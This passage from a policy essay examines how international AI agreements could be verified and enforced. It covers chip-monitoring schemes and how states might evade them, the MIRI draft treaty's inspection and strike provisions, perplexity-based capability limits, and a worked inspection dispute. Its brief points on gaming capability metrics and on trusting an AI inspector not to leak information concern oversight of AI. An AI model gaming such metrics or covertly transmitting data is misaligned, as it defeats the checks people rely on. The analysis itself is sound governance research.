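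More elaborate checks would rely on technology that does not yet work well enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. A state could probably get round these until researchers had made substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. They could start soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a company used less than a certain amount of computing does not prove that its system is safe.

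Rivals would have to trust the equipment too. *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in monitoring (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests passing everything through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and shutting the chip down if they disagree. It also suggests testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors took apart one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. The scheme combines this managerial inspection with enforcement, since it relies on the threat of retaliation after detection to deter cheating.

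### Red lines and the MIRI draft treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues also want rules and inspections, but would back them with the threat of sabotage. They recommend that governments tell each other which acts of sabotage they might use, separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI, and place large data centres far from cities. A government that could credibly threaten a project could also demand to inspect it. In effect, the two sides would agree on red lines, and each would sabotage a project that crossed one. This might prevent attacks on harmless data centres, but the two sides could still disagree about whether a project had crossed a red line.

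The MIRI draft sets out a fuller procedure. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, or calculations, and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen such chips running at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. To deal with time lag, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

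A party that suspects another of a violation notifies it and the council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation is not good enough, the council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other parties may watch the site and search anyone leaving. The host and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

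This is jawboning with deadlines, but it has a serious gap. The council orders inspections only by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of itself, and probably a finding against itself too. The snapback in the Iran agreement avoided this problem.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A party with credible evidence can also act without waiting for the council. It should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short. It must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, which is more than most Article 51 letters contain. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary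 and proportionate.

Scher and colleagues base these strikes on Article 51 of the UN Charter and call them pre-emptive. But their draft lets a state act when someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start, even though an attack on anyone may be years away or may never come. Parties might argue that they consented to such strikes by signing, but the draft also covers states that never signed. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' obligations to the UN prevail over their other treaties, so a private agreement could not make these attacks lawful. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as precedents, but in both countries inspectors knew less afterwards.

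A treaty without a threat of attack would have other weaknesses. Finke concludes that if states could not switch off each other's chips, damage to a violator's reputation would be the main reason to comply. That damage would matter less if a state with very advanced AI no longer needed to trade with other states. Finke would also let a party withdraw with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. A party could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired the chips. A lawful way out might also reduce the temptation to cheat.

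### Reassurance or a list of targets

Locating every large group of chips would help a rival choose targets for a strike as well as judge whether the program is a threat. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can help an attacker applies directly. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so the two states best able to attack a data centre would also know the most about it.

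The extra danger is probably small for the largest sites. Satellites can already see big data centres above ground, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe that nobody can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. An inspector's count of the chips inside would add little that a missile planner needed. Details of the cooling, power supply and computer security would be more useful to a saboteur. A small or hidden site would lose more, since its location might be its only protection.

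Some proposals would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that confirm their location by how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world. This might disclose only a general area, which could show that a chip had not left the country without revealing its exact location. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a site and report only whether it complied, although they call the idea speculative. Both sides would first have to trust the system and be sure that it transmitted no other information.

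Whether inspection is practical also depends on who is inspecting whom. China and the United States could each tolerate some exposure to the other's inspectors, because an attack on either would risk a nuclear war. A weaker country that let either of them count its chips would lack that protection, and after the attacks on Iran it might reasonably refuse. Reassurance through inspection is therefore more practical between China and the United States than between either of them and a country it could attack at less risk.

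### Limits proposed in late 2026

A proposal from OpenAI in November 2026 shows how hard it is to define a limit. *People must remain in control of the future*, by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

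Perplexity is simple to define. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that a model gave to each of the N pieces of text that actually came next in a test. Then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

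The formula is exact, but a rule based on it could still be ambiguous, because laboratories would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into pieces, both of which affect the result. Perplexity also describes a model only after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. He argues that the measure is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. American officials did something similar with missile-defence tests under the ABM Treaty.

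*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, gives some evidence of how large this gap might be. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52 per cent as fast as scores for the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result applied to the leading companies' private models, a fixed limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not apply, particularly if a limit led companies to put more effort into the other methods.

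Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. The two competing companies voluntarily exchanged data and argued about definitions, which is close to what the managerial model recommends, but their exchange does not bind any government.

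Britain proposed an agreement between governments on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their article. In the speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could help as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did, by letting one government learn that a frightening event in another country was an accident. Governments could agree to "human oversight" while meaning different things by it, so they would need a way to settle what it required.

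### A suspected training run

A hypothetical case shows how far management could go. States A and B have joined a treaty like the MIRI draft, and both sit on its council. A's satellites find an unregistered building in B with heavy cooling equipment, and A's spies report that it holds 20,000 chips, each equivalent to an H100. At half their maximum speed, the chips would pass the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, but would need 117 days to reach a hundred times that. B could therefore have broken the rule before its first reply was due, while the system A fears might still be months away.

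A sends its question, and B answers within five days. B might say that the chips only run existing models, which the treaty allows. The technical body could then rule on whether this counts as training. If a company had moved the chips without telling the government, other states could help B trace them. If the building was new and awaiting registration, the parties could set a date for registering it. So far, the managerial model is useful for handling each answer, and A has no good reason to threaten anyone.

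A then asks for an inspection, and B allows it. The inspectors find the 20,000 chips, but B's records account for only 70 per cent of the chips' working time over the previous sixty days. In the missing time, the chips could have done about 15 times as much computing as the cap allows. B blames faulty software. The managerial model still applies here, because the inspectors can rerun some of the recorded work, interview the staff and ask to install monitoring devices.

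B now refuses to let the inspectors return and blocks a second inspection in the council. It says the devices would expose military work and help A to plan an attack. Baker and colleagues note that parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but the strength of that sign depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse. Suppose that, before the refusal, A thought there was a 40 per cent chance that B had carried out a secret run, and that a guilty state would refuse nine times out of ten. If an innocent state would refuse three times out of ten, B's refusal raises the chance to 67 per cent. If fear of attack would make an innocent state refuse six times out of ten, the chance rises only to 50 per cent. A's threats would therefore make B's refusal weaker evidence of a violation.

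Under the managerial model, A still has some steps to try at this stage. It can publish its evidence, offer B a matching visit to one of A's own sites, accept inspectors from a third country or propose a device that records less. Each offer answers one of B's stated reasons and makes the next refusal harder to defend. If B rejects them all, it is openly defying the treaty's procedure, so jawboning has done what Chayes and Chayes expected of it.

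The managerial model gives A no further guidance. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in egregious cases, but they do not say how sure A would have to be that this is one. Under the enforcement model, A would weigh the downsides of sanctions, sabotage or bombing, including B's likely response, against the danger. The Charter would require A to get the Security Council's authorisation before bombing, and B or an ally might veto it. Meanwhile, if B used all 20,000 chips for the suspected run, the run would reach a hundred times the cap in about fourteen weeks.
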